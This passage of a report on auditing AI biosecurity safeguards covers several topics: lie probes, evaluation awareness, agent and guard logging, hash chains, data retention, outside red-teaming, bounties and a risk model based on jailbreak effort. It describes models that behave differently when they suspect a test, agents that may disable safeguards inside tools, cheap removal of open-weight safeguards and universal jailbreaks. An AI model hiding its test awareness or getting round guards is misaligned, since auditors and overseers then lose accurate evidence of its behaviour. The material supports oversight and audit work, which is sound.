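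Access to the model's internal layers mattered most for detecting manipulation. With only the model's final predictions, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. For detecting lies, access and queries could partly replace each other. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers scored 0.90, one with 100 transcripts and access to a single layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer scored 0.98.

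A biology audit probably involves all three kinds of problem. A refusal rate, like the fairness gap, is an average over the model's outputs, so an auditor who wants to measure it should ask for more queries before asking for access to the model's internal layers. If she suspects that the developer is substituting answers, she may learn nothing from more queries through the same interface.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model denied knowing the answer when the user stated a harmful purpose, which is close to what an auditor would look for in biology. On another, in which the model gave a different answer under similar pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Adding training examples usually made performance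 on new kinds of lie slightly worse.

These are simulations, and the classifiers in the first two tasks have only five inputs each. The probes also learned from labelled faults, which a real auditor searching for an unknown fault wouldn't have. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, documents or logs, so we still don't know how much a lineage record helps compared with more queries.

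### Models that recognise a test

When asked, frontier models can classify transcripts as tests or real use with accuracy well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Some also mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and system cards typically report how often this happens. But the rate may be unreliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such remarks in its own tests, but cautions that the models were probably sometimes aware of being tested without revealing it.

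Training also changes how often models make these remarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research that followed OLMo-3, whose checkpoints are public, through its training. The remarks were almost absent during pretraining, became much more common once the model trained on example answers, fell with DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. A low rate in the final model may therefore mean only that the model has stopped mentioning tests. If a developer measured the rate at every checkpoint, an auditor could see where it dropped.

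Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study in which mentioning a test raised refusal rates in Kimi K2.5, and another in which such remarks had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Experiments that alter a model's internal states give stronger evidence that recognition matters. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that changing a model's representation of being tested changes whether it complies with harmful requests. Anthropic found that suppressing awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some kinds of misbehaviour more likely.

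An example with invented figures shows how much this could inflate a test result. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests that it thinks are tests and 80% of the rest, and that it suspects a test in nine out of ten test requests but only one in ten real ones. The auditor would measure a refusal rate of about 97%, while the rate in real use would be about 82%. More test requests would only make her more certain of the wrong figure. The gap might be smaller for blunt requests about weapons, because real ones look much like tests.

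Auditors can make their tests more realistic, though the tests still need much improvement. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how often transcripts of automated coding audits passed for real use. The average was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic tests, which is mildly reassuring, but cheating on code is different from helping with a weapon. A biology auditor would need the equivalent material from the developer, including the tools that scientists connect to the agent.

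### Weights that anyone can change

Everything so far assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights. In a 2026 study of several open-weight models, RAND found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap, according to Steph Guerra.

Auditing a model's refusals before such a release therefore gives little evidence of what a determined person could get from the model afterwards. Publishing the original fingerprint lets users confirm that they have the audited version, but someone who wants an altered copy will make one, and has no reason to run it on hardware that reports the change. The auditor should test the model with its refusals removed, because an attacker can use it in that form. The result then depends mainly on the model's knowledge, which makes data filtering more important than alignment training.

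Few developers seem to test open-weight models with these risks in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of evaluation approaches for these models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the approaches, and most met none. Faults found after release are also hard to correct, because a fix to published weights reaches only the people who choose to install it, whereas a company that hosts its own model can fix it for every customer at once.

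## Deployment: logs of agent actions and guard decisions

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what the model does, but it cannot log what downloaded copies do. An agent's log has to cover every step the agent takes and how the guard responded, whereas a chatbot's can be little more than a list of messages.

### Reconstructing one run

A run is everything an agent does on one task. To reconstruct it from the log alone, an auditor needs:

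- The identities of the user, the agent and, if another agent started this one, the parent agent. Otherwise she can't trace a helper agent's action back to the person who set it going.
- The versions of the model, system prompt and guard at each step, with the guard's thresholds, because a developer may update any of them during a long run.
- Every input, tool call and result, in full and with its time, including any retrieved text that may have redirected the agent.
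- The guard's signals, such as scores and keyword matches, and its decision, including decisions to let something through.
- Any human approval or override, with the identity of the person and what that person saw.

The invented log entries below show a short, harmless session in which a teacher wants to compare two fluorescent proteins and buy a classroom kit. These proteins glow under blue light and are common in school experiments. The run uses model M4, system prompt P12 and guard G9, which allows any step that scores below 0.30 and holds the rest for a person to review.

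| No. | Time | Who acts | Event | Guard's score and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | User U7 | Asks agent A1 to compare the proteins and order a kit | 0.04, allow |
| 2 | 10:00:05 | Agent A1 | Starts agent A2 to find published brightness values | 0.03, allow |
| 3 | 10:00:09 | Agent A2 (parent A1) | Searches a protein database for both names | 0.03, allow |
| 4 | 10:00:11 | Database | Returns two records | 0.05, allow |
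| 5 | 10:00:40 | Agent A1 | Runs a script that draws a chart | 0.02, allow |
| 6 | 10:01:10 | Agent A1 | Drafts an order for one kit | 0.31, hold |
| 7 | 10:03:30 | Reviewer R2 | Reads the order and approves it | Override of entry 6 |
| 8 | 10:03:32 | Agent A1 | Sends the order and reports to the user | 0.04, allow |

In a real log, each entry would also repeat the versions and link to the complete text, code or file. Entries 6 and 7 show that the guard held the order and that an identifiable reviewer released it. If the log recorded only scores and outcomes, the auditor would see that an order went out despite a score above the limit, but she couldn't tell whether a reviewer had approved it or a fault had let it through.

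OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users can set their own rules and which go through a separate check before they act. These agents' logs should also include the rules in force and the result of each check. An always-on agent may have no clear last step, which makes it harder to decide where one run ends.

Even the teacher's log reveals what someone was working on. In a company laboratory, the same fields could contain unpublished research or patients' data. Replacing names with codes such as U7 helps a little, but the requests may still identify the person. The developer therefore has to control who can read the log as carefully as what goes into it.

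### Which tool calls to record

Biologists use many specialised programs, and most calls to them don't interest an auditor. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experimental planning, and less on tools for harmless classification or quality control. It also lists tool calls, code execution, data access and the way the agent combines steps as places where warning signs may appear.

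Logs should include the code an agent writes and the data it loads, as well as its calls to tools on a list of risky ones. The brief warns that agents may be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help a user build a new one for a narrow purpose. The log would then contain no call to a listed tool, and the evidence would be in the code and data. The brief also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside a tool, so the recorder should run outside the tool, where the agent cannot access it.

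In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven leading models. The agents first had to choose a suitable tool for a stated function. Many scored about 80%, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design scenario. They then had to operate two tools, which meant navigating each tool's code, recognising what information they needed and running basic operations. Most could do this only some of the time, and they often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working alone.

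These results suggest recording the following:

| Stage | What to record | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Searches, pages read, tool chosen | Whether the agent supplied expertise that the user lacked |
| Preparing the input | Files opened, data loaded, changes made | What the agent was working on |
| Running the tool | Code, settings, errors, retries, output | Whether the attempt worked |
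| Acting elsewhere | Orders, messages, instructions to laboratory equipment | Whether the work left the computer |

The output is especially important because the user's prompt may be a poor indicator of what the agent achieved. Lee and colleagues varied the amount of biological detail in their prompts and found that more detail did not reliably improve performance. A guard that screens requests for expert vocabulary could therefore miss a vague prompt that led to a working result.

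The closed models also often declined tasks that involved viral proteins or other risks. Lee and colleagues count both a model's own refusals and blocks by an external filter as "denials". This is reasonable for measuring what a user can get, but a log should record the two separately. Otherwise, a filter could hide a weakness in the model, as happened with the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant.

### AgentTrace

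*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a software package that does much of this recording without changes to the agent's own code. It puts a wrapper around each of the agent's public functions. When the agent calls one, the wrapper records the start, runs the original function, and then records its completion or an error, along with how long it took.

AgentTrace sorts events into three groups, called surfaces. The operational surface consists of the agent's function calls. The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the language model, including any reasoning the model writes out. The contextual surface covers interactions with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access. Every event has a timestamp, a trace ID that links the events of a run, and a span ID for the individual step. An investigator can therefore start from a web request and work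 back to the function call and the model output that led to it.

The design would help a programmer find a bug, but it has several gaps as an audit trail:

- The wrapper stores summaries of a call's arguments and results instead of the full text, so a detail that matters for biology may be missing.
- The shared fields include the agent's name but not the user, the guard's version or a human approval.
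- If recording fails, the agent keeps working. This is sensible for most software, but for a biological design tool it would be safer to hold the call until the log entry exists, even though a fault in the log would then stop legitimate research.
- AgentTrace captures outside requests by modifying common software libraries. A script that the agent writes and runs as a separate program might not use the modified versions.

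AlSayyad and colleagues report no experiments. They say the package adds minimal overhead but give no measurement, and they did not test whether an investigator could reconstruct a run from its logs.

### AGENTSAFE

*AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), proposes a broader framework that includes several of the missing records. One of its main examples is a hospital's diagnostic agent. The process starts with a register of everything the agent can do and the risks of each ability. Software then checks each proposed action against written policies, and the system logs every version of those policies. If an action belongs to a class that needs human judgment, a person sees the action, the reason for it and its expected effects, and the system records whether they approve, modify or deny it.

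The developer cryptographically signs each tool call and decision with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the content hasn't changed since. AGENTSAFE then joins the records into an Action Provenance Graph, which links prompts, plans, tool calls and outcomes. In the teacher's session, an auditor could follow the links from the order back through the approval to the original request.

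AGENTSAFE is still only a proposal. To test it, Khan and colleagues propose running 50 to 100 scenarios and measuring, for instance, how often the safeguards block malicious instructions hidden in a document and how often they stop a harmful action in time. None of their proposed measures covers the audit trail. To test it directly, researchers could give investigators logs from runs where the researchers know what happened, with entries removed from some of the logs, and count how often the investigators reconstruct the run correctly and notice the missing entries.

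Signing each log entry also doesn't rule out tampering. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a false entry, and deleting an entry leaves the signatures on the others valid.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Both designs record the model's written reasoning, but auditors could easily give it too much weight, because the text may not reflect what led the model to act. Some models, for example, recognise a test without mentioning it. AgentTrace also captures reasoning only when the model's output separates it from the answer.

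If an agent's written reasoning describes a check of file formats but its tool call submits a design job, the auditor should rely on the tool call. The reasoning can still be useful when it contains a harmful plan, because a guard can catch the plan before the agent carries it out. Harmless reasoning is much weaker evidence, because the agent's actions may not match it.

### The replay test

A log gives the guard's decision, and an auditor will want to know whether the guard really made it. She can check by running the logged input through the same guard again, in four steps:

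1. She selects entries from the log, including ones where the guard let the step through.
2. She loads the archived guard and confirms that its fingerprint, thresholds and policy match the versions in those entries.
3. She gives it exactly the input it had at the time, including any earlier conversation.
4. She compares the new scores and decisions with the logged ones.

If the log shows "allow" but the replay gives "block", the guard may have been off, the threshold may have been different or the account may have had an exemption. If the log shows "block" but the replay gives "allow", someone may have changed the entry or archived the wrong version.

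Rounding alone can cause some differences. The same guard may give a score of 0.299 on one computer and 0.301 on another, which is enough to reverse a decision at a threshold of 0.30. The auditor should therefore first run some inputs repeatedly to see how much the scores normally vary, and then compare scores as well as decisions.

A random sample can show that false entries are rare, but it can easily miss the few that exist. If 200 decisions in a million are false, a sample of 3,000 has about a 45% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰). A guard is often much smaller than the model it protects, so the auditor may be able to replay every decision. Otherwise, the auditor can concentrate on scores near the threshold, exempt accounts and steps just before a call to a design tool.

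The agent is much harder to replay than the guard. Its answers are partly random, and the databases and websites it used may have changed, so the log has to preserve the original results. AlSayyad and colleagues list replay as a use for AgentTrace's files, but those files contain summaries, which a guard may score differently from the full text, so they would not be enough for this test.

If replaying the logged inputs through the same guard reproduces every logged decision, the log matches the guard's behavior. The decisions could still be wrong, because a guard that missed a harmful request the first time will miss it again. To find those errors, auditors need either to have experts read a sample of what the guard allowed or to run a newer guard on the old inputs.

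### A hash chain with four entries

The replay test can expose a false decision, but it can't show whether someone edited the input or removed the entry. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function that computes the fingerprint. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous fingerprint.

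Take four entries about the teacher's order. Real fingerprints are much longer, commonly 64 characters, and the ones below are invented.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 reads "Guard allows the order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent drafts an order | 4f | 4f |
| 2 | Guard holds the order | b2 | 91 |
| 3 | Reviewer approves the order | 0c | e7 |
| 4 | Agent sends the order | d8 | 35 |

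Suppose an employee changes entry 2 to hide the guard's objection. If he doesn't also change the stored fingerprints, the auditor recomputes the second one, gets 91 instead of b2, and knows that something has changed.

A more careful employee would also replace the last three fingerprints with 91, e7 and 35. Every entry would then match its fingerprint, so the chain alone wouldn't reveal the change. But if the auditor had received the latest fingerprint, d8, when the log was written, she could compare it with 35 and see that the history is different. She needs only that fingerprint and a reliable record of when she received it, not a copy of the log.

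The outside copy also reveals deletions. If the employee removes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in 0c instead of d8. The protection starts only when the copy leaves the company. If the company sends the latest fingerprint every hour, an employee has until 11:00 to rewrite a 10:05 entry without detection.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent had sent a second order while the recorder was off, the four entries would still produce the hash d8. The auditor needs to compare the log with another record, such as the supplier's list of orders, the number of calls on the customer's bill or the tool provider's own log. This makes an omission hard to hide unless the other record has the same gap.

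### Logs that contain hazardous text

The replay test needs the exact input, so a complete log of a biology guard would collect the most dangerous requests in one place, along with any harmful answers the guard failed to block. Someone who stole the log could learn the harmful biology and which wordings the guard missed.

One response is to leave the text out of the log. At a hackathon, Chew of Cornell University built a prototype credential system for people who use biological AI tools or order DNA. Its audit events form a hash chain but exclude biological prompts, sequences and reviewers' notes. This is sensible for recording whether a person had authorisation, but a guard's log without the text would make the replay test impossible, and nobody could judge whether a decision was right.

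A better arrangement is probably to put a fingerprint of the text in the chain and keep the text in a separate encrypted store. The auditor could run the replay inside the developer's secure systems and take away only the counts, while a few vetted biologists read a sample. The developer should add a secret random number to each text before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short request and check whether its fingerprint matches. The developer could later delete the text without breaking the chain, but the auditor could then no longer repeat the test.

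### Signed records for biological design

A developer's log ends where the agent passes its work to another organisation's software. The company that makes the DNA may see only the finished sequence. NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed sending information about the design's origin, editing history and intended use along with the sequence. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that this record could show who performed each operation, when, and with which tool, and that a synthesis company could use it to screen customers.

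In June 2026 RAND published *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to make records of this kind tamper-evident across different tools. It combines structured records of how a design came about with signatures tied to a particular piece of hardware. Tying the signing key to hardware makes it difficult to copy the key and sign false records elsewhere. The proposal also uses hash chains and an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them.

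For example, a researcher improving an enzyme for laundry detergent might use one program to propose changes and another to predict the enzyme's shape. Each program would sign a record of its step and link it to the previous record. The synthesis company could then check that the history is intact and ends in the sequence on the order. An auditor of an AI agent would gain a second record of the same tool calls, which she needs to find entries missing from the developer's log.

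The signatures would not show that the design is safe. Someone can sign a false statement of purpose, or run open-source design software on a computer that produces no signatures. A missing history is also weak evidence of dishonesty as long as most honest customers don't have one.

According to Berke and colleagues, the technical parts are mature and proven in neighbouring fields. They consider three other obstacles more serious:

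- No institution exists to run the shared infrastructure. Someone would have to decide which signing keys to trust, who may read the records and what happens when a check fails.
- The burden would fall unevenly on researchers. A university group that writes its own software would probably find it harder to comply than a large company with a compliance department.
- Few institutions have the staff to review the records and act on them. A synthesis company that receives thousands of valid histories still needs someone who can recognise a worrying one.

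Berke and colleagues therefore recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. They also want groups of synthesis companies to try voluntary submission. A voluntary trial could show how much the system would burden honest users, but it would reveal little about dishonest users, who could decline to take part.

### How long the records last

An auditor can run all these checks only if the text has been kept. OpenAI and Anthropic set retention periods based on the model, the customer's contract and whether a classifier has flagged the text, so flagged biology requests appear to follow the same rules as other suspected misuse.

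Anthropic has stricter rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention of 30 days for their prompts and answers, and it lists Fable 5.2 as covered from 9 November 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this retention is needed because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

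When Anthropic's classifiers flag text as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. These periods apply to both business customers' chats and consumer plans.

By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

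A 30-day retention period is short for biology, where OpenAI expected misuse of ChatGPT agent to take weeks or months. If someone misuses an agent over 90 days and nothing triggers a flag until the end, the text from the first two months may already be deleted.

Keeping flagged text for longer also skews the evidence available to an auditor. At a yearly audit, she might find up to two years of requests that the guard flagged but only one month of requests that it let through. She could study in detail the harmless requests it wrongly flagged, but most of the harmful ones it missed would have been deleted. Keeping a random sample of unflagged traffic for longer, under strict access rules, would correct this. Under its Private Retention arrangement for some customers, OpenAI may similarly keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review.

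An agent's records may also be stored in several places under different rules. On OpenAI's interface, files that an agent creates in a hosted workspace disappear when the workspace expires. Data sent to an outside tool falls under that tool provider's policy. Anthropic's policy covers prompts submitted to Covered Models and their outputs, but Opus 4.8, to which Fable has passed most biology requests, is not a Covered Model. An auditor would have to ask whether Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8's answers to those requests for the same 30 days.

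### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Banks, hospitals and drug companies often can't let a supplier store their data, so both developers have offered zero data retention, which means they don't keep prompts or responses after answering. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes exceptions for data it must keep by law or keeps to combat misuse. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June, it stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, and many of its regulated customers found those models difficult to use.

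In August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the text stays in storage the customer controls, where automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the text, for example in an appeal.

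Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026, the same day Axios published *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems will search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive biological capabilities. Flags will go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The system is due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

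An auditor working at the developer could therefore do quite different things depending on the customer's arrangement:

| Arrangement | Text the developer keeps | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms at either company | Recent traffic, typically for 30 days | Recent decisions in both directions |
| Flagged chats at Anthropic | Up to two years | What the guard caught |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, which it can impose on particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks | Text that its classifiers flag | What the guard caught for those customers |
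| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | None, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse | The number, type and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic's customer-held storage | None, if the customer chooses this option | The text only if the customer agrees |

Storage under the customer's control is a reasonable compromise for detecting misuse. If a bank employee misuses the model, or a thief uses the bank's stolen password, the bank has good reason to investigate. The arrangement is weaker if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the people who receive the detailed warning may be the ones responsible. OpenAI would at least learn that there had been an alert.

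This is a bigger problem for an audit of the guard, because the developer can't replay the guard's decisions without the inputs, and a count of alerts doesn't show what the guard missed. A customer could send the latest fingerprint of its log to the developer or an auditor every hour, so that it couldn't later alter earlier entries unnoticed. It could also agree in advance to let an approved outsider replay a random sample of decisions inside the customer's own systems. Customers who were misusing the most capable models would probably refuse unless access to those models required such an agreement.

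## Outside tests of working safeguards

An auditor can't replay the guard's decisions on customer requests that never enter the developer's logs, but she can send requests of her own. Outside testers do this with systems that are in use or close to release, trying to get answers that the safeguards should block. The evidence they produce doesn't depend on the developer's records, although the developer usually picks the testers, sets the terms and publishes the summary.

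### The UK institute's principles

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, proposed a procedure for judging safeguards in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. "Users may not seek help with weapons" is a rule for users, while "the safeguards must stop a novice from getting such help" is a requirement that a test can refute.
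2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person with access from getting harmful answers, some keep the person out altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of it or assess what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people find new jailbreaks after release.
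5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers the first four steps fairly well for biology. The main attacker considered at OpenAI's High capability level is a novice pursuing a known pathogen. The safeguards include refusal training, a two-stage monitor like ChatGPT agent's, action against accounts and a programme for vetted organisations. OpenAI reports several kinds of test and promises to continue testing after release.

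The fifth step is harder to check because OpenAI's full case for the safeguards is in an internal Safeguards Report. The card is a public summary that leaves out details useful to attackers. AISI suggests that developers show the full justification to relevant third parties and perhaps publish a redacted version.

Following all five steps still wouldn't make two developers' results comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether biology safeguards work or how they compare across models. It recommends shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and a false-positive rate for harmless prompts. It also recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.

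### Government tests

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test models before release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites the two governments' joint 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an indication that models were then highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says voluntary testing with both bodies helped the company understand the threat, but gives no results for its safeguards.

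A government test of a model may not test its safeguards. In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run of a cybersecurity test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off. Turning them off is the right way to measure what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed, but the result doesn't show how often they fail. The same applies to biology tests, so a developer who says "AISI tested the model" should also say whether the safeguards were on.

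The UK has since put more money into both AI testing and biosecurity. On 24 October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new organisation backed by up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will first work on detecting outbreaks early and speeding up vaccines and treatments.

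According to Hindustan Times, the lab's second objective is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The announcement is vaguer. It promises research on biological risks, including those enabled by AI, but doesn't list testing developers' safeguards among the lab's initial work. If the lab did run such tests, it would be testing two companies that supply up to two-thirds of its resources. AISI seems a more natural choice to run them, and it received extra funding in the same package. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, puts the increase at 120 million euros, but this figure, like the others in the article, appears to be in pounds.

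### Contracted tests of GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with BioTIER, its refusal benchmark. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, so the share that got through fell by about half. It also refused more benign requests, 4.7% compared with 1% for Sol.

It isn't clear how risky the remaining 17% of answers were. BioTIER counts an answer without real substance as a refusal, so these were substantive answers, but SecureBio observed in its assessment of Sol that such answers vary widely in risk. OpenAI's own biology test gave much better scores, with 99.8% safe responses to severe requests and 97.0% to dual-use ones. OpenAI ran that test on the model without its monitors, and adding monitors should only increase refusals. The gap therefore probably comes from different prompts,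 different views of what a model should refuse, or different grading. An auditor would need both sets of prompts and answers to find out which.

Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, also tried to break the safeguards. They had grey-box access through a testing interface that showed the decisions made at different stages of the safeguards, which ordinary users can't see. Some knew OpenAI's policies and systems from earlier launches. None of the four found a jailbreak that counted as a finding, meaning one that produced behaviour the policies forbid and left the model able to do the task reasonably well.

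OpenAI doesn't say how many testers did this work, how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made, and it doesn't separate biology from cybersecurity. The four teams might have spent most of their time on cybersecurity, where Astra had just reached the Critical level.

OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. In its own searches, it also found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks. OpenAI added mitigations and says it is still testing them, but it gives no retest result. SecureBio's repeat test of the corrected GPT-6.2 Astra variant is a better example for auditors to follow.

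### Bounties

A bounty pays people outside the company for weaknesses they find. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes the terms of OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. People with experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity could apply, and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026. The main prize of $25,000 was for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of OpenAI's test questions without triggering moderation. Partial successes could earn smaller amounts. Hindustan Times describes a $50,000 OpenAI bounty for vetted applicants, which may be a separate round. Neither account gives results.

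The bounty covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Weaknesses in ChatGPT or the API were out of scope, and those products may have different safeguards.

The prize also has to compete with what other buyers would pay. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a developer buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. The novice they assume has up to $30,000, so in principle someone with a working jailbreak could get more from an attacker than from a $25,000 bounty. Most security researchers presumably wouldn't sell to an attacker, but a bounty is meant to reach people whose motives the developer doesn't know.

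The three 2026 tests differ in what an outsider can learn from them:

| | SecureBio | Four private red teams | GPT-5.5 bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop |
| Access | A safeguarded test configuration | Grey-box, with feedback from each stage | The product, for approved applicants |
| Time | Not given with the results | Not given | About 13 weeks |
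| Serious weaknesses | 17.1% of requests marked for refusal got through, with varying risk | None that met the criteria | Failure First wrote before testing began |
| Retest of fixes | Comparison with the previous model only | No result given | – |

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

If a red-teamer needs 20 days to get past a safeguard, someone still has to decide whether that is long enough to stop an attack. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to convert this kind of result into an estimate of risk, which a developer can compare with a limit it set in advance. AISI took part in the work, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible method.

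Experts first write a set of requests that represent the route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil them, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The results give a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got the assistant to fulfil after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

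When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds a penalty to their time, because actual bans would keep interrupting the work. The penalty is based on how long a banned user needs to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

The expected harm per year is:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

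The red team's result changes p(t):

p_safeguarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q )

An attacker makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those r requests. The safeguards therefore delay the attacker by E(r) in reaching the same chance of success, and some attackers give up before then.

In an example with invented numbers, one novice a year makes an attempt and sends one request a day. There is a 60% chance that the novice gives up after 50 days, a 30% chance after 100 days and a 10% chance after 200 days. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds one day to each request, so the novice gets only 25 requests answered in 50 days. The chance of success is then the same as after 25 days with an unprotected model, set here at 0.2%. The values in the last column, which makes a different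 assumption about evasion, are linear interpolations between the invented points.

| Days spent | Probability | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected model | Success if each request costs an extra day | Success if evasion costs 20 days once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.36% |
| 100 | 30% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 200 | 10% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
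| Weighted average | | 0.41% | 2.80% | 0.82% | 1.94% |

With one attempt a year, the averages are also yearly probabilities of a successful attack. The unprotected model adds 2.39 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguarded one adds 0.41. If the developer had set its limit at 0.5 points, it could release the safeguarded model.

### The assumption that carries the result

The calculation assumes that evasion continues to take time. Suppose the red team had fulfilled 20 requests after 20 days of evasion. They might have spent a day on each, or spent all 20 days finding a universal jailbreak that then worked on every request. In the second case, the model would add 1.53 points of risk, three times the limit. If someone then posted the jailbreak online, the next attacker would spend almost no time on evasion, and the added risk would approach the unprotected model's 2.39 points.

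In this example, twice as many attempts would double the added risk to 0.82 points. If real attackers needed only half as much time per request as the red team, the added risk would rise to 1.07 points. Misjudging the testers' skill can therefore distort the estimate more than an equally large error in guessing the number of attackers.

Clymer and colleagues recognise the danger of a universal jailbreak. They want the red team to keep looking for jailbreaks after release, with enough time and money to search as attackers would. They also want the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took about three months to cross the limit after the safeguards collapsed, because each attempt to cause harm takes a long time. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days.

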